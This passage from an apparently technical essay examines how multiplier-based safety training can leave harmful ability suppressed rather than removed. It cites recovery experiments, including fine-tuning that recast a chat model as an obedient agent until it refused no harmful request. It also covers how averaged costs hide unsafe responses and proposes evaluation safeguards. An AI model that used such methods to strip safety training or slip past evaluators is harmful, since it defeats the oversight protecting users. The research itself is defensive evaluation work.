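| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The last column is the most striking. Unrelated data could hardly have retaught the model the removed material, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

Xu and colleagues tried to reveal the model's hidden ability by rewording the inputs, adding a prefix meant to bypass safeguards, supplying five examples from the removed set, and storing the model's parameters at lower precision. Accuracy never exceeded 0.03%. Evaluators who only sent prompts to this model would have concluded that the ability was gone.

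More aggressive unlearning did lasting damage. When the same method used a learning rate five times as high, the model reached only 2.1% even after training on all the removed material. A score of zero after a collapse can therefore mean that the ability is hidden or that it has been destroyed.

One of the unlearning methods in these tests, from *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025), maximises forgetting while using a learned multiplier to limit the loss of performance on everything else. At a moderate learning rate, this method cut accuracy on the removed material to 14.7%, but brief retraining raised it to 72.1%. This shows that primal-dual training can leave suppressed knowledge recoverable. It does not show what happens when a safety penalty weakens, because the multiplier here protects knowledge the model should keep. Lowering it would make forgetting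 stronger, whereas lowering a multiplier on harmful behaviour would make that behaviour more likely.

The other recovery studies don't involve a multiplier, so they support only the analogy. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that safe behaviour itself can vanish and return quickly. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially resisted every harmful request in a standard test set. After ten training passes through ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent, it resisted none. Ten training passes through ten refusals then restored its safety score to about 99%.

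In a more controlled experiment, the same researchers trained a model to answer questions about invented people, then trained it on questions about new people. Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To find out what remained, they briefly retrained saved checkpoints on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The checkpoints from those 150 steps answered nearly all of the test questions correctly, and the one from the end of training still scored 96%. The retraining could not have supplied the answers, because the two halves did not overlap.

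Palit and colleagues recovered hidden facts without retraining. They compared the weights of a 1-billion-parameter language model before and after it learned new facts, then removed the largest direction of change from each weight matrix. This largely reversed the collapse, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. In one set of runs, the edit restored most of the old facts even though ordinary training never brought them back, so an ability can still be present when further training does not reveal it.

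An ability that a model never learned is much harder to bring out than one that was suppressed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after filtering text related to biological threats out of the data. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on such text. The researchers report that several hundred steps can consistently undo safeguards added after the main training. A policy in a temporary collapse has already learned its task, so it should resemble the suppressed models more than the filtered ones.

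Ordinary further training could restore a suppressed ability by accident. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless training examples can bring back forgotten content if they share its sentence format, even when they concern different people or things. Harmless examples about the same subject in a different format did not bring it back.

Two studies of smaller models support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret suppressed by edits to the model returned after one to three steps of direct training on it. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same level of confidence, so the edits gave almost no protection. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) partly exposed a suppressed output by restoring one parameter from an earlier checkpoint, but warns that unlearning in large language models may follow different dynamics.

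Given these experiments, it is risky to treat low ability in a trough as permanent, although none of them raised a multiplier on harmful behaviour, lowered it again and measured how much of the behaviour returned. The task reward remains throughout constrained training, so training itself pushes the ability back up as $\lambda$ falls.

### Averages over prompts

An average can hide harmful responses even when evaluators test at the right moment, because safe responses can offset them. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem in Safe RLHF "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. The policies in a mixture can offset each other in the same way.

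An overshoot in $\lambda$ can widen the gap between the average cost and the cost of the worst responses. Suppose 950 of a model's 1,000 responses have a cost of −10 and the other 50 have a cost of 20, so the average is −8.5. If the overshoot makes the safe responses more cautious and lowers their cost to −14, the average falls to −12.3, even though the 50 dangerous responses haven't changed.

Peng and colleagues tested whether an average constraint would eventually remove unsafe responses. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint made it no safer. The study directly concerns multipliers because its baseline, Safe RLHF, uses one.

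Their alternative, RePO, penalizes each response for its own positive cost, so a safe response cannot cancel an unsafe one. For safe responses, it optimizes only reward. The penalty weight rises with violations up to a cap and never falls. The table shows their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 judged responses to a largely different set of prompts.

| Training | Average cost | Responses within the limit | Safe according to GPT-4 |
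|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.5 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| RePO | −12.4 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's average cost was well below the limit, yet almost a quarter of its responses had a cost above 0. It also lowered the helpfulness score by 1.20, while RePO raised it by 0.16. These results fit the idea that an average constraint can make a model overcautious on easy prompts without fixing its responses to hard ones. RePO still produced unsafe responses, and its permanent penalty could keep a model too cautious on prompts similar to those that caused violations.

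In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) give each training example its own multiplier, so the pressure can be high on difficult examples and low on easy ones. On a safety task, the average violation among the worst 5% of examples was 0.31 when the constraint applied to the average across examples and 0.09 with separate multipliers. The model trained with separate multipliers also stayed closer to its helpful reference model.

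A stricter average limit does not necessarily remove the largest violations. They remained when Hounie and colleagues tightened the average limit on a task that ranks search results. This shows that averages can hide a dangerous tail. However, the researchers used small models and reported only final results, so their experiments don't show how the tail changes during a swing in $\lambda$.

The penalised measure can also improve while the behaviour it is meant to track does not. For example, a cost model that reacts to alarming words can miss harmful responses that don't use them, a weakness that Pandit and colleagues identify in Safe RLHF.

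### What would expose an episode

The simplest safeguard is to log $\lambda$ or $\beta$ at every update, which takes one number per constraint. The log should also include any cap on the multiplier and the stored total it is computed from, since a multiplier at its cap looks steady even while that total grows. Oscillation in the log does not establish that capability fell, because some oscillating multipliers do little damage. Logging is also less useful with newer methods. RePO's penalty weight never falls, so a log of it cannot show a swing, and a method with one multiplier per example produces thousands of curves.

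Reporting the worst costs alongside the mean would reveal safety compensation, but it takes many more responses. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, about 400 responses are enough to estimate the mean to within 1 unit, but the worst 5% of them are only 20 examples. To be 95% confident that fewer than one response in 1,000 is harmful, an evaluator must see about 3,000 responses with no harmful ones, or 30,000 across ten checkpoints. The worst costs also depend on the cost model, so people should read some of the highest-cost responses, and a random sample in case the model has missed harmful ones.

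Evaluators can separate willingness from ability by recording whether the model refused, tried and failed, or tried and succeeded. In the earlier example, these shares were 50%, 5% and 45% before the collapse and 50%, 35% and 15% in the trough. The model refused as often as before but failed more often when it tried, so it had become less able, not less willing. Multiplying its current attempt rate (50%) by its earlier success rate per attempt (90%) gives a rough forecast of the rate of harm after recovery, here 45%.

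This method needs more careful grading and a set of harmless tasks that use the same skills. If success on the harmless tasks falls too, lost ability is the likely explanation. The harmless tasks also show whether the model refuses too much. Hounie and colleagues measured both refusal and helpfulness in their final models. With separate multipliers, the model refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its general helpfulness score fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average constraint lowered the score by 9%. The main difficulty is grading vague answers, which may be polite refusals or failed attempts. With 200 tasks, an attempt rate of 50% also has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so small changes in willingness would go unnoticed.

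Evaluators can also use the multiplier to decide when to test. In the worked example, $x$ reaches its extremes when $\lambda$ is changing fastest. $\lambda$ falls fastest at $t = 1.62$, when $x$ is 0.11, and next rises fastest at $t = 3.24$, when $x$ is 1.39. Tests at the highest and lowest points of $\lambda$ would miss these extremes because $x$ is at the limit then. They would read 1.00 every time, like the third schedule in the first table.

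This relation holds for the ordinary multiplier rule. If the rule adds a proportional term, evaluators should watch the stored total instead. With Ziegler and colleagues' rule for $\beta$, they should watch the KL divergence directly, because clipping hides how far the divergence is off target. Noisy measurements will also cause false alarms.

Since nobody can identify the fastest change until it has passed, triggered testing requires frequent checkpoints. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Resuming training faithfully also requires Adam's two running averages, which take 4 bytes each per parameter and bring the checkpoint to 70 GB, so a hundred checkpoints take 7 TB. The trigger depends on the cost or divergence that the training system measures, so it cannot detect harms that these leave out. A few tests at random times would partly check for such harms.

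The last safeguard is to repeat the harmful-task tests after capability has recovered and $\lambda$ has settled. This is the most direct way to find out whether a low harm rate in the trough reflected safety or incompetence. If the run ends before recovery, evaluators can briefly train a copy of the checkpoint, as the unlearning researchers did. Each copy needs its own training run and a full set of tests. It also needs strict isolation, because the extra training may produce the dangerous model the developer was trying to avoid.

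The result also needs a control, because further training may teach an ability instead of revealing one. The training tasks should not contain the answers to the test tasks, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. For comparison, the same training could be given to a model that never had the ability, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. A failed recovery is harder to interpret, because more training might have succeeded. In Xu and colleagues' tests with unrelated data, accuracy was 0.02% after training on the smallest amount and 65.7% after training on ten times as much.
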